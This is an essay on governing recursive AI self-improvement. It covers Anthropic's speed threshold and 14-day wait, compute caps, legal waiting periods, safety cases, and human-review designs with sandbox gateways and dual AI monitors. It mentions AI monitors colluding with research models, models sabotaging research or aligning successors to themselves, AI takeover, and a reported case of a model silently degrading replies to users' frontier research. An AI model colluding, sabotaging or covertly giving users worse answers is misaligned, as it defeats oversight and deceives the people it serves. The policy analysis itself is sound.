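### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in two of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR thought the report did not adequately support this conclusion and would probably have disagreed with it based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

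METR criticized Anthropic for counting a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". A more serious fault was that Anthropic's argument dealt with full automation and missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

By August, that possibility had become the main question, because Anthropic privately estimated its speed-up at just under 2. In its review, published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The two judgements are compatible because such a threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

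In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already met it. By the end of the month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had said it meets the threshold, which is a stronger statement than the one Cotra quotes.

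METR calls it "plausible" that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and the public evidence supports that better than a definite yes or no. METR's main estimate of 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that fastest stretch was 20% quicker than the average, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The policy also requires that the trend look likely to bring further acceleration, which is unsettled. However, Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, and AI only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of it. Even Tadepalli's estimate that AI caused less than half of the acceleration could satisfy the second condition.

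If the model had officially crossed the threshold, the consequences would have been fairly modest. The policy requires a full outside review when a model has crossed the threshold and the public risk report omits information readers would need to judge it. METR had already reviewed the section on automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by another METR team, had covered the section on misaligned models.

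However, that second review would not have met the policy's standard for mandatory reviews, which requires that reviewers be free to publish anything that isn't confidential. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It used neither right, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. They tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable.

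### Why a threshold on speed is hard to apply

Testers can examine in a few days whether a model has reached a threshold on ability. A threshold on speed is based on how quickly a series of models is improving, which a company can measure only after several models exist.

Suppose a company's capability index normally rises by 10 points a year, and the pace suddenly doubles to 20. After three months the index has risen by 5 points instead of 2.5. If each model's score is uncertain by 2 points either way, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 2.8, so the extra 2.5 points could easily be noise. After a year the gain is 20 points instead of 10 and the change is clear, but the company has already made progress that would normally have taken two years. A rule that requires firm evidence of a doubling will therefore trigger late, even though early warning matters most when progress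 speeds up.

Anthropic tries to address this by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This gives an earlier warning, but it replaces a measurement with the company's forecast about its own work. Forecasts of 1.9 times and 2.1 times could rest on almost the same evidence yet lead to opposite conclusions about whether the threshold has been met.

Earlier indicators would help. In its February review, METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of progress, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. For example, a company could set one threshold for when agents complete half of its research tasks without help and another for when they choose the next experiment. Reaching either threshold wouldn't prove that progress had accelerated, but staff could check both every month.

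*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time. Perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss, has no set of questions that a model can exhaust, so it is less prone to the ceiling that distorts benchmark scores. But it is a poor guide to what agents can do, because much of their recent improvement comes from training after the stage that perplexity measures.

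### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic's waiting period is the restriction most directly aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use it for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the waiting period as a small first step towards a speed limit.

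If such a model finishes training on 1 March, capability researchers keep using the previous model until 15 March. The wait covers only capability research, so alignment and security staff can use the new model at once. During those two weeks, AI-assisted capability research continues at the speed the older model allows.

Anthropic's 14-day wait leaves little time to learn about a new model. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had access for ten working days, or two weeks. A similar test would take up the whole wait and leave no time to act on the results. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's current one. He calls the current rule an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

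Some of the wording will need interpretation. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and each update in a series of small ones might be too minor to count. The end of training is also hard to define, because companies often save versions of a model partway through and continue post-training for months. If researchers could use an unfinished version to design the next model, some of the work that the wait is meant to delay would happen before the wait began.

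Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if its security and alignment work isn't ready. Smaller experiments continue. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, and called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff for security and monitoring, and that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

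According to Constantin, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in the months before the announcement. More than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads, were moving by the end of November. These moves could matter more than the two-week wait if those people were making the decisions about research direction that agents still make badly. But Anthropic could easily move some of them back, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

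Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause lasts until the company has better filters against misuse. It protects the public from misuse but does little about RSI, since a company can still use a withheld model to build the next one. In August, for instance, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release a model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, and that it was not slowing development broadly. Delaying a model's use inside the company affects RSI more directly, and Anthropic says it has once delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

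### What other companies restrict

OpenAI has also paused training, but its reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. During the pause, the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold.

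OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out measures for three stages: research, use inside the company, and release to customers. Models train in offline environments, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has connected to the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, according to a Japanese report on the policy, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

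These measures are valuable against a model that tries to escape or attack other systems. Constantin reports that the monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing bill. But the measures limit where a model can act, not the purpose of its work, so a model could obey every rule, stay off the internet, and still spend all its time designing its successor.

In September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026) explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI based the decision on the model's behaviour rather than on how much it could speed up research.

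Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less that bears on RSI. Google DeepMind has its two levels for machine-learning research but has announced no waiting period like Anthropic's. Like Amodei, its chief executive has expressed worry that no company can slow down alone without regulation. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but sets no level for AI research. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 covers misuse and loss of control. For loss of control, it relies partly on a public honesty test, on which a model must lie less than half the time. This rule is far easier to check than a doubling of progress because a computer can mark the test, but a model that passes easily could still speed up AI research tenfold.

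The leading Chinese companies have disclosed even less about any limits they have set. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory tested models for signs of uncontrolled AI research. The framework does not bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, none of which had published its own threshold for AI research at that time. A company may have unannounced internal limits, but rivals can't rely on limits they don't know about. This weakens the hope that one company's restraint will make it easier for the others to slow down.

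### Who can check, and what each company can change

Anthropic has the most developed system of checks. Under its policy, at least 200 employees see the full risk report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its own procedures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

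Outside evaluators provide a more independent check. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and he says this work has begun. The 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages other companies to do something similar. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace best shows what such access can produce and, because of the redactions, what its limits are.

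An evaluation also may not check whether a company is keeping its promises. METR said that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, examined whether AI agents working inside AI companies might act against their developers. It did not examine whether the developers were keeping within limits on self-improvement.

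At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI sets out its legal duties in one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and practices that may go beyond the law in another, the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic makes a similar separation, so both companies can weaken a voluntary promise without changing the document that regulators enforce.

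Anthropic's board can change the scaling policy after consulting the trust, but the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. These rules don't cover the 14-day wait, which is not in the July policy. Amodei describes the new measures as steps the company hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, Anthropic could shorten the wait, or decide that it doesn't apply to a particular model, without a vote or public notice.

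In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to treat thresholds loosely. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he thinks they will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. If a model seems dangerous but technically falls short, he expects them to act as though it had crossed. Anthropic's conduct fits the second prediction better than the first. It restricted itself in November although its policy did not require it to, and its July rewording probably made no difference to its case, since its pace had risen rather than stayed level. But the same discretion would let a company under more commercial pressure loosen or ignore a threshold, and Anthropic has answered to public shareholders only since November.

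Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Outsiders will eventually be able to learn roughly when Anthropic's next model began training from staff, suppliers or the model's release date. Only internal records would show whether a capability researcher used a new model on the ninth day after training. The central logs that Anthropic plans to keep of its AI development would include this, and an embedded evaluator could find and report the answer if Anthropic grants access to the logs and allows publication.

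## Which self-improvement loops to limit, and by what means

Because a company can loosen its own limits without public notice, most proposals for slowing recursive self-improvement (RSI) rely on a law or an agreement between countries. Either would have to define which loops it covers. A ban on all use of AI to improve AI would outlaw routine tasks that companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data, while a ban on only full RSI would exclude nearly everything that has sped up research so far.

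### Sorting loops by risk

In December 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit research organisation, began a series on this problem. In the first part, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Four properties of a loop are relevant to both questions, and four imagined cases show how these properties differ.

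| Loop | What it changes | Human review before the next model | Compute | Who checks the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model speeds up chip code | How fast the chips work, not what a model learns | An engineer can read every change | Little | A clock and a trusted version of the code |
| Agents run thousands of small training experiments overnight | The recipe for the next model | People see the winners, not every experiment | A lot | An automatic benchmark, such as loss |
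| A new model writes training data for its successor | The successor's knowledge and habits | People can read only a sample | Little for the writing itself | Often another model |
| A model designs its successor alone | Everything | None | A very large amount | The model itself, or tests it can influence |

A rule based on only one of these properties would misjudge some loops. Compute is the easiest to measure, but in Anthropic's August study, about 2,400 training examples written by Claude Sonnet 5 substantially changed another model's behaviour. A loop that uses little compute can therefore affect a successor more than one that uses a lot. The presence of a person is also a weak test, since an engineer who approves 3,000 results in one morning has not reviewed them.

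Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a column from a Chinese newspaper, proposes five levels of regulation:

1. Ordinary help with research needs no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and leave logs.
3. A system that forms its own hypotheses and modifies a model's structure gets restricted access to resources and must pass outside tests.
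4. A system that does most of the development work needs a special licence and continuous auditing.
5. The law would in principle ban unsupervised full RSI. Any experiment would need the highest level of security and a joint international evaluation.

The chip code belongs at level 2 and the model designing its successor at level 5. The overnight experiments are at level 2 if people choose what to vary and at level 3 if the agents do. Training data doesn't fit the scheme well. A model writing it at a person's request looks like level 1, but it can still pass a hidden fault to every later model. A better scheme would give a higher level to any loop that shapes a successor's behaviour, however routine the work. Huxiu partly covers this with a separate rule that no single system may control every stage of a loop, including evaluation.

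### A legal waiting period

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period that would initially last 60 to 90 days and that an agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.

Under Anthropic's rule, researchers might still use an unfinished version of a model before the wait begins. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a procedure that would close this gap:

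1. During training, the company regularly saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint, and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
2. For a fixed number of days after that, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The number starts at 10 and could rise to 90.
3. The company may continue training the checkpoint in the meantime.
4. The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.
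5. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as another model causing damage.

The third point is a deliberate concession, because if the wait also blocked further training, companies would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and untried improvements to their methods would pile up.

A waiting period would hardly affect work on chip code, because the previous model can do it almost as well. The overnight experiments would also continue with slightly weaker agents. The wait is more useful when a new model writes training data, since testers would have two or three months to find faults before the model could pass them on. But it would only delay a model that could design its successor alone, so preventing full RSI would take a further rule or a much longer wait.

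### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project has modelled these delays. Its first milestone is automated AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They all expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

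| Limit | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automated AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automated AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
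| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. He generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The late pretraining run has the smallest effect because other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model's estimate of this delay is slightly too low.

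A short wait does little to slow progress because researchers still have the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the labour uplift from AI doubles every six months. A 60-day wait leaves researchers using models from two months earlier, which give them about 21% less uplift. By Greenblatt's formula, software then improves about 12% more slowly. A 14-day wait would slow software improvement by 3%, and a nine-month wait by 44%. The same wait has more effect when AI is improving faster. If uplift doubled every month, a 60-day wait would leave researchers with a quarter of the uplift, and software would improve 53% more slowly.

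In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid RSI from the point at which people can no longer stop it, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. His estimate is more favourable to Anthropic than the modelled 37 days because he assumes that no progress happens during a wait. Even the 60-day wait, which would add about four months, falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes slower development will provide.

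*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a longer delay, in which companies would do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

All the modelled delays depend on a single account of how AI research speeds up, from the AI Futures Project. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed that account so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good test result will lead to real value, a skill that is hard to score. This moved the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. If hard-to-score work slows research that much, AI companies have more time to prepare than the AI Futures Project expects, and a delay may also have a different effect.

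### Caps on R&D compute

A cap on R&D compute would limit a loop's supply of chips instead of the age of its models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. Their cap is broader than the usual meaning of R&D compute, because it includes final training runs and the agents that do research. It would work in four steps:

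1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the time used, and the code or data involved.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else.
3. The company publishes the totals.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

In a longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a new disclosure every two weeks. Each would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capability work.

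In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability work and about a fifth for customers. A 15% cap would cut the compute share for capability work by a factor of 4.3. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone would roughly halve the pace of software progress. The real effect should be larger because the company would also have fewer chips for research agents and training runs. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking control, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

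A cap set as a share of compute also weakens as a company grows. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year. If its supply of chips grew at that rate, 15% of the total after about a year would be as many chips as 64% was at the start. Alek Westover, also writing for the AI Futures Project, mentions an alternative that avoids this problem by fixing the limit on AI research spending at 10% of the company's total compute spending at the end of 2026.

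A cap would most clearly limit the overnight experiments, because they need so many chips. Faster chip code would become more valuable, since it would let a company do more research within its allowance. Writing training data takes relatively little compute, so a company could continue most of it by cutting something else. A cap would also let a model design its successor alone, if the project fitted within 15%.

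#### Separating capability work from safety work

A cap requires someone to decide what counts as capability work, and much research improves both capabilities and safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. This prevents companies from avoiding the cap by relabelling their research, but it makes some alignment work compete with capability research for the same small allowance.

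Lifland and colleagues try to avoid the classification. One of their options requires a company to use at least 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. It could still do capability research within that share, but it would be giving the results to its rivals. However, any useful method it published would reach every developer, including those with weak safeguards.

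Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. In the main calibration, taking it from customers early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. This is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research, which is a reason to doubt that slowing capability research is always the most efficient way to reduce risk. But the result depends on extra safety compute reliably producing useful knowledge, which is least certain for faults that nobody can yet test for.

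#### Concealment

A company could evade a cap by doing the forbidden research on chips it doesn't report. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade a waiting period the same way, by running its newest model on unmonitored chips. Nearly every limit short of switching the chips off therefore needs a verified account of how they are used.

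Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allows. That error would weaken the cap but not make it useless. Work done on another company's chips is harder to catch because it never appears in the log.

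#### A cap and a wait together

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, with little confidence, and favors combining the two. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period matters more later, when each new model is much better than the last.

SB 27, a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would do both from April 2027. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, but it does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026).

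They also found a serious loophole. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As methods improve, new models below that threshold can outperform older ones above it, so a company could do its research with small new models and largely avoid the wait. Outside verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain a year if all goes well, but they call that quite optimistic.

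### Blocking models until their safety catches up

A waiting period or a cap slows a company down whether or not its models are dangerous. Amodei would also let the government block a release, a training run or the use of a model inside the company if the risk to the public were unacceptable. In a common version of this idea, the company writes a safety case arguing that the model won't cause serious harm or escape control. If independent auditors are not convinced, the company must stop until it has dealt with their concerns.

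This approach could avoid a lot of unnecessary delay, because a company with a safe model could proceed at full speed. It also gives companies a reason to do safety research, since better evidence would get their models approved sooner. Lifland and colleagues consider a well-run system of this type the ideal. Their example is a legal limit of 1% existential risk per month, which would still add up to about 11% over a year.

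*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody can yet run a system of this kind well. Researchers don't know how to show that a model capable of causing a catastrophe is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous development would then probably continue with official approval. Auditors might also block a safe model for too long.

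METR reviewed Anthropic's models and agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. Auditors of more capable models would need other evidence.

Westover's other main objection is to the policy's timing, which he compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A company might also develop dangerous methods without using a dangerous model, and someone could steal the methods. Agents running thousands of overnight experiments could produce such methods even if every agent had passed its audit.

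A safety case examines a model, but most worries about RSI concern what people use the model to do. If auditors approved a model without conditions, it could speed up chip code, write its successor's training data or design the successor on its own. Blocking its use inside the company would stop all three, including the harmless chip work. The approval would therefore have to specify permitted tasks, and auditors would again need a way to decide which loops to allow.

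Westover prefers an immediate stopgap, such as a six-month waiting period or tight limits on research compute, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk. Starting with a stopgap makes sense for full RSI, where a wrong approval might be irreversible. It is less convincing as a reason to give up safety cases altogether, because auditors would learn to judge them partly by trying.

### Required human review

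Requiring people to approve important changes would limit the loop directly. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) propose a detailed version of this rule in *How to govern self-improving AI*. An AI research model would work in a sandbox, a closed environment, and could act outside it only through a gateway. The gateway would be ordinary software rather than an AI model. It would record every action, allow only approved operations and be able to stop the work at any time.

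Before a project began, researchers would sort its expected actions by risk. Routine work could go ahead at full speed. Changes that are hard to reverse, such as those to the next model's training process or the tests it must pass, would need a written justification and human approval. A person would also have to approve every successor model before it was created.

Because no person could check every action, an AI monitor from the same company would check them all. That monitor might share the research model's blind spots or collude with it, so a second monitor from another company would check every non-routine action and a sample of the routine ones. Either monitor could freeze the work, but only a member of an outside review panel could restart it.

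Under these rules, work on the chip code could continue almost without interruption. Reading the records of 3,000 overnight experiments at five minutes each would take 250 hours, so people would review only the few changes that a company wanted to use in its next model. Training data would probably count as a change to the training process and need approval, though reviewers could miss a fault spread thinly across millions of examples. A model could no longer design its successor alone, because a person would have to approve the result.

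Ginns and colleagues tested the design on paper against five imagined incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems had shown in experiments. The controls would have stopped three of the incidents before they took effect. A real trial would be much better evidence, because the design depends on people understanding what they approve. If no reviewer understands the methods a successor uses, requiring a signature delays the successor but gives people little control over it.

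Companies may also refuse to let a rival's monitor inspect their most valuable research. Review would take more work as they delegated more research to AI. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Rules adopted now would require fewer changes to existing work than rules adopted after that share had grown.

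### Rivals, China and an international pause

Any limit on one developer raises the question of what its rivals will do. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the decision to start RSI when another party faces the same choice. A simple example shows why the level of risk matters. Two companies can each start full RSI or hold back:

- If neither starts, each gets an outcome worth 60.
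- If either starts and no disaster follows, the winner gets 100 and the loser 25. If both start, each is equally likely to win.
- A disaster is worth 0 to both, and it is equally likely whether one company starts or both do.

| Risk of disaster | Start alone | Hold back while the rival starts | Both start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 12.5 | 31 |

At a 20% risk, each company does better by starting no matter what its rival does, so both start and get 50 instead of 60. An agreement to hold back would therefore need penalties. At a 50% risk, a company that knows its rival is holding back gets 60 by holding back too and only 50 by starting, so reliable verification might be enough to sustain an agreement. If the companies disagree about the risk, though, the more optimistic one may start anyway.

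Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and China is the rival that American policymakers worry about most. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a lead of a few months. As AI does more of the work in AI research, extra chips can increasingly do the work of extra researchers. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal.

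America could keep its compute advantage even under a strict cap. If American companies used 15% of their compute for capability work and Chinese companies used 64%, America would still have about twice as much compute for that work. But Parrack also considers a case where China pools its compute and America does not. If four American companies split the American total equally, each would have only about half as much research compute as a single Chinese project. A short slowdown therefore looks feasible, but a long one would depend on export controls, security against theft, or an agreement with China.

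Lifland favours an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing a temporary pause simply by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. This would stop overnight experiments, the writing of training data and any work on a successor model. It would also stop models from improving chip code, but that would be harmless if the pause was short.

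An international agreement to stop recursive self-improvement (RSI) would require detecting secret data centres and finding out what the known ones were doing. Ginns and colleagues say no such agreement is in sight, so they concentrate on controlling RSI rather than stopping it.

Political support has nonetheless grown quickly. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In September, several heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) says this was the first time heads of state recognized that companies can't manage AI's risks alone, and that world leaders called for an international governance institution.

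Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The institute is also a partner in the research programme behind Jackson's analysis, as *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)* (2026) announced. Brakel wants countries to press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately and to keep it limited until research has made it safe. He also wants investment in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China, and he opposes any law that would shield AI companies from liability.

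So far, American proposals from government and industry focus on observation. The White House accord that Amodei cites favours embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has proposed that a US government centre measure RSI. Measurement would reduce reliance on each company's own estimate of its speed, and evaluators could check whether a company was obeying a cap or a wait. Neither would slow a company unless a law attached consequences to the findings.

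### Arguments against any slowdown

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues against even a temporary pause. According to wolajacy, AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and, in the short term, on rapidly growing investment. On this view, a pause would frighten investors and probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little funding. The world might then never develop superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

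The benefits at stake could be very large, and GovAI notes that an intelligence explosion could bring them much sooner. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) answers that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little, and that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology for long. This is a good reply to the fear of a permanent stop, but a delay would still harm people who would have benefited from an earlier medical treatment.

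The financial argument applies most directly to limits that delay a model's release. In June, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that companies have only a short time to earn high profits from a frontier model before competitors catch up, so every week of delay matters (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2026). A waiting period that covers only research would let a company sell its new model at once, and a compute cap could free more chips for paying customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, a cap of about 20% raises the customers' share from 19% to 51%. Investors might still pay less for a company whose next model would arrive later.

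Leicht (2026) takes a position between the two camps in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He thinks a pause would be a blunder, because development might resume later in worse conditions, but that a controlled slowdown is worth working out. He warns that policymakers will probably try a slowdown soon and may choose a poor version if nobody has prepared a better one. The loophole in SB 27 shows how easily this could happen, even with expert advice.

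Limits could also entrench the leading companies. Under a 15% cap, a company with two million chips can use 300,000 for capability research, while a challenger with 200,000 chips can use 30,000. The leader still has ten times as many, but the challenger can no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its chips to research. SB 27's spending threshold would exempt most small companies, but not a large challenger.

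Access to the best models raises a similar problem. In June, Anthropic limited Claude's help with building frontier models and said users would not see when this happened. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research. Anthropic could still use its own models without the limit, so the rule slowed its competitors more than itself.

A legal waiting period could have the opposite effect if it applied only inside the company that made the model. Under SB 27, a start-up could use a new model for AI research immediately, while the model's developer had to wait. This would help smaller competitors, but Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would get back to the developer. Extending the wait to customers' AI research would prevent this, but it would also require the developer to monitor what its customers do and decide which of them are building a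 rival.
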